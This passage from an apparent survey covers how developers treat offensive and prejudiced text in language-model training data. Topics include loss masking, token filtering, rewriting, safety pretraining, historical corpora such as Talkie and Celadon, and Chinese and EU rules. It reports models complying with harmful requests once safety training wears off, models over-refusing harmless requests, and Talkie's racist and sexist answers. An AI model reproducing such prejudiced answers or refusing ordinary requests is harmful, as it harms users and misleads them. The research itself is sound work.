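Another way to separate the two skills is to change which words count towards the loss. Suppose a web page reads, "Go home, you filthy tarvo. Moderators removed this comment and banned its author." Ordinary training teaches the model to predict every word. If the software leaves "filthy tarvo" on the page but drops it from the loss, the page doesn't train the model to produce the phrase. The model is still trained to predict "Moderators removed", and it will do that better if it has learned that using "tarvo" gets people banned.

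Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested two versions of this idea. Where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual token, the losses are:

| Token | Loss |
|---|---|
| Harmless | −ln *p* |
| Offensive, masked version | 0 |
| Offensive, unlikelihood version | −ln(1 − *p*) |

Masking leaves the model's prediction of an offensive word out of the loss, while the unlikelihood version increases the loss as the model gives that word a higher probability. If the model gives an insult a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is only 0.01, so the model learns to avoid the word in that context.

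The researchers reran the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's training, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. A classifier then scored each sentence in those documents for toxicity. Of the 212 million tokens in those documents, only 34 million were in sentences that scored above 0.99, while 97 million were in sentences that scored below 0.0001. Nearly half the text in the rejected documents was therefore harmless by this measure.

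Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way. The ordinarily trained model also produced significantly more toxic text than any other model in the experiment. The original OLMo produced the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising it. The new methods kept their advantage after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. In a control that the 4chan experiment lacks, a model that read only the non-toxic Reddit sentences got no better at recognising toxicity, so familiarity with forum chat was not enough to improve recognition.

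The unlikelihood version did worse on harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.91 compared with 17.14 for the masked version, perhaps because it had learned to avoid Reddit's style along with the insults. Wang and colleagues applied the penalty only to sentences that scored above 0.99, because applying it more widely made the model slightly worse. A classifier's mistakes do less harm with masking. If the greeting were masked by mistake, the model would get no practice in writing it but could still learn from the reply.

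Rathi and Radford trained larger models from scratch with token-level methods, though they targeted medical knowledge. They compared masking with removal, which replaces each unwanted token with a blank placeholder so that the model never reads it. Removal produced the 7,000-fold increase in the computing power needed to learn medicine, compared with about 30-fold for filtering whole documents. When asked medical questions, the models trained on filtered tokens gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", yet they did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects far from medicine.

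Models trained on the filtered text did slightly worse on biology, which lies close to the boundary of what was filtered out. The method also needs a classifier that can judge individual words in context. Rathi and Radford built one with 224 million parameters, and running it uses a small fraction of the pretraining budget. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more text that the developer wanted to keep.

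Surprisingly, removing medical tokens from the training data made the models easier to control. After some training in refusing medical questions, the model trained without those tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it hardly ever refused ordinary requests. A model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

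Rathi and Radford doubt that this would carry over to toxic text. They explain that a model can recognize a medical question because the question is full of words the model never trained on, whereas an insult mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, although they could distinguish both from everything else. Similarly, a model that had never trained on "tarvo" might detect that the word was unfamiliar without being able to distinguish the forum comment from the judgment that quotes it. Masking therefore looks like a better choice than removal for offensive text.

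### Rewriting

Rewriting changes the passage without changing how the model is trained. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite 100,000 post-and-reply pairs from the same 4chan board to remove the toxic content. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, compared with 0.14 for conversations that Gemini invented from scratch. The rewritten messages were also far more varied than the invented ones, because each started from something a person had written.

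To check whether the rewritten messages kept the original information, the researchers had Gemini extract facts from the original messages and turn them into quiz questions. A smaller model trained on the rewritten messages answered 92% of 5,000 questions correctly, more than it did before the training. However, Gemini picked the facts and rewrote the messages under a single set of instructions, so the quiz can't reveal anything that Gemini overlooked. The quiz also tests only facts about the world, not whether the model can still recognise abuse, and rewriting removes the examples that would teach it to.

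The main drawback is the computing power required. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, rewriting a corpus takes about a third as much computation as training a model on it. A developer only has to do this once and can reuse the result. Their experiments on removing personal information suggest that a small model with some extra training can match a large one, which would reduce the computation needed.

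A newer method tries to change only the words that need changing. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, trained a small model on hate speech and ran it alongside the model doing the rewriting. At each step, software compares the two models' predictions and makes the words that the hateful model favours most strongly less likely. The method then produces several versions of each passage and keeps the one with the highest score:

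score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity in meaning to the original

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much politeness counts relative to fidelity. For 42% of prompts, GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, produced at least one toxic continuation among 25. After further training on the rewritten text, that share fell to 18%. Shao and colleagues present the rewritten text as a substitute for the original in any kind of training, but they tested it by fine-tuning existing models, which had already been trained on plenty of untreated web text. They also used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to evaluate the models.

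The formula penalizes any rewrite that corrects a prejudiced claim, because the correction changes the meaning. Polite rewriting may have done little to reduce stereotyping in the BabyLM experiment for a similar reason.

### Explaining why a passage is harmful

One answer is to rewrite the text and openly change its meaning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They left the safest documents unchanged. A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or other forms that explain the danger. For example, a web page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The most harmful documents became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. The researchers also turned those dialogues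 into articles with a moral lesson.

They then tested how often each model complied with harmful requests. All the models had received safety training and refused almost everything at first. The differences appeared after the researchers trained them further on mathematics problems, which tends to wear safety training away:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% |
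| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | 8.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to filtering. A model trained on only the safest documents was easier to misuse than one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model never learned how to respond to unsafe material. But filtering also removed a good deal of ordinary information, and a five-point difference between two training runs could be partly due to chance. The safer conclusion is that filtering alone didn't help.

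The warning tag in the last row is a marker that software inserts throughout unsafe passages, at about 5% of the positions. While the finished model writes, a search procedure can look one token ahead and drop the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. This avoids the main weakness of INST because nobody has to put a tag in the prompt. Timing also mattered, as about 30% of requests succeeded when the researchers introduced the marker only during post-training.

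The method takes a lot of computation. The rewritten documents alone come to more than 100 billion tokens, and the search adds work to every step of generating text. The researchers found no loss on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model refuses too much. Its introduction mentions a modest problem, but the researchers found none in a test of 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. The requests in these tests also cover much more than hateful language, so the results show little about how the model would handle a slur.

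### The last text before post-training

The 4chan experiment suggests that pretraining text can change how a model responds to later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) isolates that effect more carefully, though it measures refusals rather than toxic language. The study used six copies of one partly trained model, OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens. Each copy was pretrained on a final 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning.

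At that point the copies behaved almost identically. The researchers then gave them all the same DPO training for helpfulness, which made every copy less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the copy that had finished on web pages and by 24.0 for the copy that had finished on safety text. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap, with falls of 16.9 and 6.1 points.

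Protection depended on both the kind of text and the order of training. Essays about how AI should behave gave no consistent protection, although they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. The researchers also trained two copies of the model on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points, while the copy trained on it first lost 12.7. A test of a curator's choices based only on the overall contents of a corpus would miss this effect of order.

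The protection shrinks as pretraining gets longer. The same 500 million tokens of safety text gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero. Keeping the safety text at 1% of a 4-trillion-token run would take about 40 billion tokens. That would fit in a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, but the researchers had only 219 million unique tokens of safety text and had already repeated them.

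The safety text also made the model refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its general ability by about 0.9 points. Lu and colleagues used a classifier to judge how harmful the answers were, and found at most a weak difference between copies whose training ended on safety text and copies whose training ended on web pages. The evidence that safety text preserved the model's tendency to refuse was therefore much clearer than the evidence that it made the answers less harmful.

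## What should be done with prejudice in historical texts?

Old books and newspapers appeal to developers because their copyright has expired, but many are both badly scanned and prejudiced. In one American newspaper passage about work in the South, the scanning software turned "field-hands" into "flold-honds" and "excuse" into "uxoaso". The writer repeats a slur only to report what some white people say about manual labour, then attacks those people as idle. Checking the text against the printed page would correct the spelling but leave the slur, whose purpose is clear only from the rest of the passage.

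Arnett, Jones and colleagues used this passage in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) while designing a filter for Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of public-domain text that at the time came mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries.

### Modern classifiers on old pages

Arnett and colleagues first tried an existing toxicity classifier, trained on modern web text. It gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to Bible verses about what the Israelites may eat and 0.97 to a French text about church bells with inscriptions in capital letters. A column on how to discipline staff also scored very high, apparently because it contained the phrase "fear, hate and strike". They suspect that archaic wording, capital letters and words connected with violence caused these high scores, and scanning errors made the problem worse. Word lists fail in a similar way. In one collection of old newspapers, a word that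 is now an insult for women always referred to a female dog or another animal.

The team picked these examples from the highest scores, so the examples show what kinds of mistakes the classifier makes but not how often. These mistakes do more harm here than in a web crawl, because a curator who deletes good pages from the 1850s can't easily find others to replace them.

### How Celadon learned to rate old text

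Arnett and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier, Celadon, on old text. It rates each passage from 0 to 3 in five categories: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A 0 covers neutral mentions of a stereotype or violence. A 1 means the passage implies a prejudice, and a 2 means it states one clearly but not aggressively. A 3 means it promotes hatred, calls for violence or makes a persuasive case for a stereotype. A slur by itself doesn't raise the score. On this scale, the essay's sentence about Tarvish doctors should get at least a 2, and the court judgment should get a 0.

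People first rated about 15 passages. The team compared the ratings of three language models with these and chose Llama 3.1, which rated two million passages in nine languages. The team then trained Celadon, a much smaller model, on 640,808 of the passages Llama had rated. Celadon rates 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with 205 minutes for Llama.

High ratings are rare, so the training software multiplies the loss for each rating by a weight:

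weight of a rating = 4 × log(1 + errors involving that rating) ÷ the sum of these logarithms for all four ratings

The logarithm makes the weights nearly equal. Given Celadon's errors on race in its final test, the weight would be 1.07 for a rating of 0 and 0.92 for a rating of 3. The formula therefore does almost nothing to emphasize the rare, severe cases.

The ratings are the weakest part of the project. Fifteen passages are too few to establish that Llama agrees with people, and some of the human ratings are odd. The raters gave the passage about Southern labour a 2 for race, although they described it as objective, which should mean a 0. They gave a 3 for gender bias to a column of exercises for women who want to stay slim. In three of their explanations, they discuss a dated word for a Chinese man that doesn't appear in the passages they were rating.

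Llama also made mistakes. It gave a gender bias score of 3 to a plea to release women held in convents against their will, partly because the writer mentions marriage and motherhood. Its explanation mistakes the convent for a prison. In another passage, a Southerner complains that Northerners get most government jobs. Llama labeled this as prejudice against Southerners, though it also identified the writer's contempt for Black officials.

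Some of the text is modern. The paper presents its examples of severe toxicity as extracts from historical American newspapers, but one describes a terrorist who was "radicalized online", and another ends with a chatbot declining a request. A language model presumably wrote these passages or altered them during correction. They are noise because they don't record what any newspaper printed.

Celadon's error rates come from 133,298 test passages and measure agreement with Llama, not with people:

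| Category | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering 0 | Llama's 3s that Celadon rated 3 | Llama's 3s that Celadon rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 95.1% | 92.0% | 64% | 21% |
| Gender or sexuality | 95.5% | 93.3% | 57% | 11% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 89.9% | 61% | 12% |
| Disability | 98.5% | 98.0% | 64% | 24% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 62.6% | 69% | 4% |

Accuracy looks high mainly because most passages have a rating of 0, as Arnett and colleagues acknowledge. When each of the four ratings counts equally, accuracy falls to between 70% and 75%. Celadon missed a fifth of the passages that Llama rated most racist. It also raised false alarms, since Llama had given a 0 to 26% of the passages that Celadon rated above 0 for race. That share would be higher in Common Corpus itself, because the team chose a test set with a larger proportion of toxic passages.

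### Keep, warn or rewrite

The team adds up the five ratings, for a total between 0 and 15, and deletes nothing:

| Total | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single rating of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 3 from a single category, or 4 to 6 | Keep, with a content warning written by Llama |
| 7 or more | Have Llama rewrite the passage |

The highest rating in each category is 3, so a passage must score in at least three categories to reach the total of 7 at which Llama rewrites it. An editorial calling for a lynching could get the highest ratings for both race and violence and still stay in the corpus with a warning, while a sermon with mild prejudices of five kinds could be rewritten. The total measures how many kinds of prejudice a passage contains as much as how bad they are. Arnett and colleagues deliberately made the thresholds lenient because both Llama and Celadon may be oversensitive,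 and they expect other curators to choose their own.

The developers of Apertus, who used the same annotations, set their threshold at zero, which catches many passages that Arnett and colleagues leave alone.

Rewriting does the most damage to the historical record. In the paper's example, Llama changed the "whites" and "blacks" of the passage about Southern labour into "wealthy landowners" and "laborers", and the "lazy whites" into "idle individuals". The original describes work divided by race and criticises the arrangement. The new version is polite but describes a division by class, so a model trained on it would learn less accurate history. In a second example, a Black candidate for Congress says his opponents "stole votes", which Llama softened to "mishandled votes".

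The human ratings for the passage about labour total only 2, so the team's rules would leave it unchanged. The rewritten version shows how the method works but isn't a typical result. The paper doesn't report training a language model on the treated text, so it doesn't show whether the warnings or the rewrites would make a model less prejudiced.

### Models trained only on old text

Prejudice is part of what some researchers want to study. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) compares a modern language model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 who cannot forget the Second World War. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove them from its training. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that a modern model given examples of old prose did not consistently write in the style of the period. Further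 training on old prose produced text that fooled an automated judge but not people.

Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich have trained a family of models called Ranke-4B, each only on text from before a fixed date. daily.dev lists five cutoffs (1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946) and a training corpus of 80 billion tokens. The researchers want the models to reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period. Removing antisemitic text from the 1933 corpus would make the model more pleasant but useless for studying how people wrote about Jews in 1933.

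Text from a given period passes its associations to a model, though the evidence is less precise than it looks. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) further trained modern models on 593 popular novels, one decade at a time, and had each version complete sentences 50 times. The share of answers that made a chief executive a woman rose from 8% with novels from the 1950s to 22% with those from the 2010s.

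Shorter-term changes are doubtful. The researchers suggest that feminism may explain a rise from 4% to 12% in the 1990s, but that is a rise from two answers to six. Answers that blamed Muslims for defacing a monument rose from 26% in the 1990s to 38% in the 2000s, which the researchers link to the attacks of September 2001, but the figure was already 36% in the 1980s.

A model trained on historical texts is evidence about the writing that survived and was digitised, not about everyone who lived at the time. Göttlich and colleagues cite Ahmad's warning that such models can reproduce colonial hierarchies because archives preserve some people's writing and lose other people's. The Zurich team plans what daily.dev calls a "responsible access framework" for sensitive material, similar to the way an archive may restrict who can consult certain files.

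### Talkie and its critics

Talkie, released in April 2026, was available to the public as a chatbot. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. It warns that the model reflects the values of these texts and can produce offensive output.

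Most of the work on Talkie's corpus concerned noise that nobody argues for keeping. In experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription models make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts, which are worse in a historical corpus than misspellings. Some later text also remained in the corpus, so Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

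Even with a perfect corpus, talkie's conversation would not have been purely a product of 1930. Levine and colleagues took their first example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works, but then used one version of Anthropic's model Claude to judge talkie's answers and another to produce practice conversations. After this training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern web article.

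In July 2026, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science sharply criticized talkie in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. Polay, Farr and Jack report that when a user asked whether talkie would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered no and said that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. It also called women intellectually inferior to men. The critics object that a casual user may take such answers for what everyone believed in 1930, although the corpus probably consists mostly of work by white, male and elite writers. Levine and colleagues had not published a list of their sources, so outsiders couldn't check the corpus's makeup.

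Polay and colleagues are right that a chatbot makes this problem worse. The printed record also contains the opposite view. *The Crisis*, the magazine of a leading civil rights organisation, began in 1910 under W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black scholar who had taught at Atlanta University for more than a decade. A reader using a library catalogue would find both sides, whereas a chatbot that answers "I would not" presents a dispute as one person's opinion. Still, a few screenshots can't establish how often talkie gives such answers, and a researcher who asked the same question a thousand times might learn something from the proportions. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* argues for research uses of this kind, such as simulated debates and court cases.

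According to the critics, the developers resisted adding modern guardrails in post-training because that would skew the model's answers. This is a good reason for leaving guardrails out of a research model, but a weaker one for leaving them out of a public chatbot that two modern models have already helped to train. After the release, the developers added Qwen3Guard, one of the guardrails from the audit of Common Crawl sentences. It hides flagged answers behind a button marked "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues would prefer a notice explaining that an answer is incomplete and represents a narrow view of the past.

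### A label from the New York Times

Old data can also distort the output of a tool that has nothing to do with history. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) examined a classifier that assigns topics to news stories. It had learned from New York Times articles published between 1987 and 2007 and the labels that the newspaper's staff gave them. One label, "blacks", appeared on 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the collection.

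To find out what the classifier had learned, the researchers used software that makes small changes to an article's wording and records how the score for the label changes. They ran it on 20 articles from each of four collections, with 1,000 altered versions of each article. Words such as "racism", "minorities", "Hispanic" and "women" raised the score. The researchers then tried recent stories that they had picked by hand, using the score of 0.2 above which their research tool displays a label:

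| Story | Score for "blacks" | Label shown? |
|---|---|---|
| CNN on anti-Asian hate during the pandemic | 0.04 | No |
| Fox News on the same subject | 0.35 | Yes |
| Three stories about Black Lives Matter | 0.65 to 0.77 | Yes |
| Fox News on the movement's fundraising | 0.02 | No |

The Fox News story about anti-Asian hate received the label mainly because it contained the word "racism". The fundraising story did not receive it because the writer mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", which was not yet used for the movement when the training articles appeared. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that the label works partly as an unreliable detector of racism in general.

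Six stories are a small test, and prejudice doesn't explain every failure. The classifier could assign only the 600 most common labels, and the labels for Asian Americans weren't among them. It missed an abbreviation because its training data was old. A stronger sign of inherited attitudes is that the highest-scoring articles in both the New York Times collection and recent national news were often about police, courts and violence. In a sample from news outlets that serve Black communities, the highest-scoring articles covered more varied subjects, and the classifier's confidence was lower. An editor who used the label to find stories about Black Americans might therefore see too many about crime.

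The original labels still accurately record how one newspaper indexed its articles, and changing them would spoil that record. A developer building a present-day tool needs new labels, or at least a test on current articles.

### Can a catalogue note help a model?

Archivists generally keep an offensive document as it is and explain it elsewhere, such as in the catalogue or a notice to readers. They record who produced it, when, and which other papers came from the same source. They may replace an insulting catalogue description, because the institution wrote it, but they don't edit the document it describes.

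Much of this doesn't reach a model automatically. *Institutional Books 1.0* presents 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, with the scanned text and separate catalogue data for each. If a developer trains on the text alone, the model never sees the catalogue. It then has to learn a mixture of periods:

P(next word | text so far) = sum over all dates of P(date | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, date)

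Suppose 20% of the passages beginning "The Tarvish are" come from old documents, and 60% of these continue with an insult, compared with 5% of the modern ones. A model that learns these proportions will continue with an insult 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16% of the time. If every passage starts with its date, the model can learn the two rates separately, and a prompt dated 2026 should lead to an insult 5% of the time. The benefit would be smaller for a prompt in old-fashioned English, because the model could already guess the period from the wording.

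The note also has to be close to the text. If the training software cuts a 130,000-token book into sequences of 4,096 tokens, the book fills 32 sequences, and a note on the title page appears in only one of them. The curator would have to repeat the note in the other 31.

The position of a warning matters too, because a model predicts words in order. A warning placed before a racist editorial teaches the model that such text follows warnings. If the warning comes afterwards, the model learns to write the editorial just as it would without one, but it also gets practice in responding with criticism. A curator could also mask the editorial's worst sentences during training.

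No experiment described here tests whether dates reduce prejudice. The closest evidence comes from toxicity tags, which helped mainly when the tag was also in the prompt. A developer could put the current date before every prompt, but a user who can change it to 1890, as a historian would want to, can get the old opinions back.

An archive's notes also describe what is missing, which a model can't learn from dates. Polay and colleagues point out that archives keep what powerful people chose to preserve, and that historians treat the gaps as evidence. A corpus can't include letters that nobody kept, but the model's users can still learn about such gaps if its developers publish a list of what they trained it on.

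## What do laws and technical standards require?

Most of the curators described so far set their own rules for offensive text. In China, a national standard sets numerical limits. European Union law requires some developers to look for errors and bias in their data, and others to describe how they removed illegal content. These rules define defects differently, and recent disputes in the United States are about who may decide what counts as an error.

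### China's 5% limit

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The standard is recommended, as the "T" indicates, but the authorities use it when companies register such services. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote its predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which directed companies to submit a safety assessment when they registered.

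Both documents restrict "illegal and unhealthy information". TC260 defined this as 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types of content listed in China's rules for the internet. For training data, both versions focus on 29 risks in four groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting ethnic hatred, obscenity |
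| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |

The appendix adds two risks, inaccurate and unhelpful content, for services such as medical advice. These two are not among the 29, so an outdated boiling point would not count as illegal or unhealthy. A falsehood would count as such if an assessor judged it "false and harmful information", which is in the first group.

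Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, data supplier or open dataset, a company must assess a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, the company must not collect from that source. It must also repeat the check after collection and must not train on text from a source that fails.

Suppose a company samples 1,000 pages from a forum and finds 30 that demean an ethnic group and 24 others that an assessor thinks harm the national image. These 54 pages make up 5.4% of the sample, so the company has to reject the whole forum, including the 946 acceptable pages. With only the 30 demeaning pages, the forum would pass at 3%. A news site with no discriminatory articles would fail if 51 articles in 1,000 harmed the national image.

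Political criticism and discriminatory speech therefore count towards the same limit. The appendix doesn't list criticism of the government, but "harming the national image" is broad enough to include it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the rules this way in its introduction to a draft of the companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). CSET explains that "safety" in that standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

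### Checking the filtered corpus

A source that passes may still contain plenty of unwanted text, so the company must then filter everything it has collected. An appendix recommends two checks on the result, which the company carries out separately for text, images, audio and video:

| Check | Minimum sample | Minimum share that must be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 4,000 items | 96% |
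| By software, such as keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% |

A corpus of one million documents would pass only if people read 4,000 of them and found no more than 160 bad ones, and software checked 100,000 and flagged no more than 2,000.

A random sample of 4,000 documents is enough to estimate the percentage of bad documents in a corpus of any size, provided that the readers judge correctly. If 5% of a corpus were bad, readers would expect to find about 200 bad documents in the sample, and the chance of finding 160 or fewer would be about 1 in 500. If 3% were bad, the corpus would almost certainly pass. But a corpus of 10 billion documents could pass the human check with nearly 400 million bad ones.

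The software check uses a larger sample, but its keyword list limits its reliability. The appendix recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. If a company uses the same list to filter and check its corpus, the check can't find anything the filter missed. The check can also reject acceptable text, such as the invented court judgment.

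Neither check measures how much acceptable text the filter removed, so a company that deleted the judgment and the greeting between Tarvish friends would do no worse in the assessment, and might do better. The standard includes a test for excessive caution in finished models, but no similar test for corpora. In its tests, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity and gender.

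The rules for labelled data distinguish more clearly between errors and offensive content. If staff find inaccurate labels in a batch meant to teach a model a task, they must relabel the batch, but if they find illegal or unhealthy content, they must discard it. For data meant to make a model safer, annotators should cover all 31 risks, a second person must approve every item, and the company should store the data separately. This safety data can presumably include insults labelled as insults, since annotators can hardly cover discrimination without examples of it.

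How strictly Chinese companies follow these requirements is uncertain. The summary in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) cites fierce competition and the rapid release of new models, and describes the authorities' ability to enforce the stricter measures as doubtful.

### The companion standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) took effect on the same day. It repeats the 5% limit and the two checks, and adds that each type of data, such as text in one language, must come from several sources, each of which must supply at least 1% of it.

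That rule allows at most 100 sources per language. An ordinary web crawl covers millions of sites, so a company could comply only by treating the whole crawl, or a large dataset made from it, as one source. The 5% limit would then apply to the average across that source. A site consisting entirely of abuse, which would fail if assessed separately, could pass the source check because it made up a tiny part of the crawl, though the later filtering should still remove its pages.

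The companion standard also requires companies to build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language. It only recommends designing filters around a language's grammar and context, although context distinguishes the judgment from the forum comment. When companies use translated text, as they would with the translated novel, they must check that its meaning is as safe after translation as before.

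The requirements are stricter for fine-tuning data, which developers use after pretraining. Companies must check it for "wrong knowledge" and "inappropriate expression", which the standard lists as separate problems. After filtering, the data should contain no known risky content, whereas the human check on pretraining data allows up to 4%. The standard also recommends searching for material that conflicts with human values or ethics, but an assessor can treat this as optional.

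### "Free of errors" in European law

The EU's AI Act treats error and prejudice separately. Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. A short summary above the text omits "as far as possible", but it has no legal force.

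Another paragraph requires developers to examine their data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Article also requires them to state their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent.

*Recital 67*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, makes clear that the requirement about errors includes labels. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on managers' ratings of past applicants. A 2 that a clerk typed instead of a 5 is an error, but a 2 that a manager gave a Tarvish applicant out of prejudice is an accurate record of a biased rating. A lawyer could argue that the prejudiced rating is also an error, because the tool is meant to predict who will do the job well and the rating measures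 something else. The phrase about intended purpose allows that argument, but the duty to examine bias applies whether or not the argument succeeds.

Article 10 has no specific rule on offensive language. The company could keep an interview transcript in which an applicant quotes an insult, as long as the transcript was accurate and relevant and didn't lead the tool to treat anyone unfairly.

Developers often need sensitive data to look for bias, such as people's ethnicity when testing whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently. European data protection law restricts the use of such data, but the AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the exception to developers of other systems and models where the data is strictly necessary. This might allow better audits of filters, though web pages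 seldom record their authors' ethnicity.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope says the rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, no developer has to meet Article 10 yet.

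### What the EU asks about illegal text

Large pretraining corpora mostly come under the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Developers who offer such models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

One section of the form covers the removal of content that is illegal under EU law. Developers describe their measures in general terms, such as blocklists, keywords or classifiers, and may keep the details secret. The instructions list child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work as particular concerns. They don't mention hate speech, although the general wording includes illegal hate speech. The form sets no limit like China's 5% and doesn't require developers to report how much they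 removed.

The EU's main definition of illegal hate speech comes from a 2008 law, Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA. It requires member states to punish intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of one, defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. They must also punish publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide and certain other crimes in a way likely to incite such violence or hatred. Member states may limit punishment to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. A 2024 directive on violence against women adds online incitement to hatred based on gender. Neither law covers sexual orientation or disability, though many national laws do.

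This definition covers far less speech than toxicity filters are designed to detect. "Go home, you filthy tarvo" is abusive, but a court would have to decide whether it incites hatred or merely insults one person. The claim that the Tarvish lack the temperament for medicine is prejudiced but probably legal. The definition also depends on the speaker's intent and whether the act was public. A person can commit a crime by shouting words that a judge may later lawfully quote, so a classifier given only the words can't determine whether they are illegal.

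Developers can easily conflate toxic content with illegal content. For example, the section on illegal content in the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the toxicity filter used for Apertus. That filter may remove some illegal text, but much of what it removes must be legal.

The rules on summaries have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular texts were in the corpus. It can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

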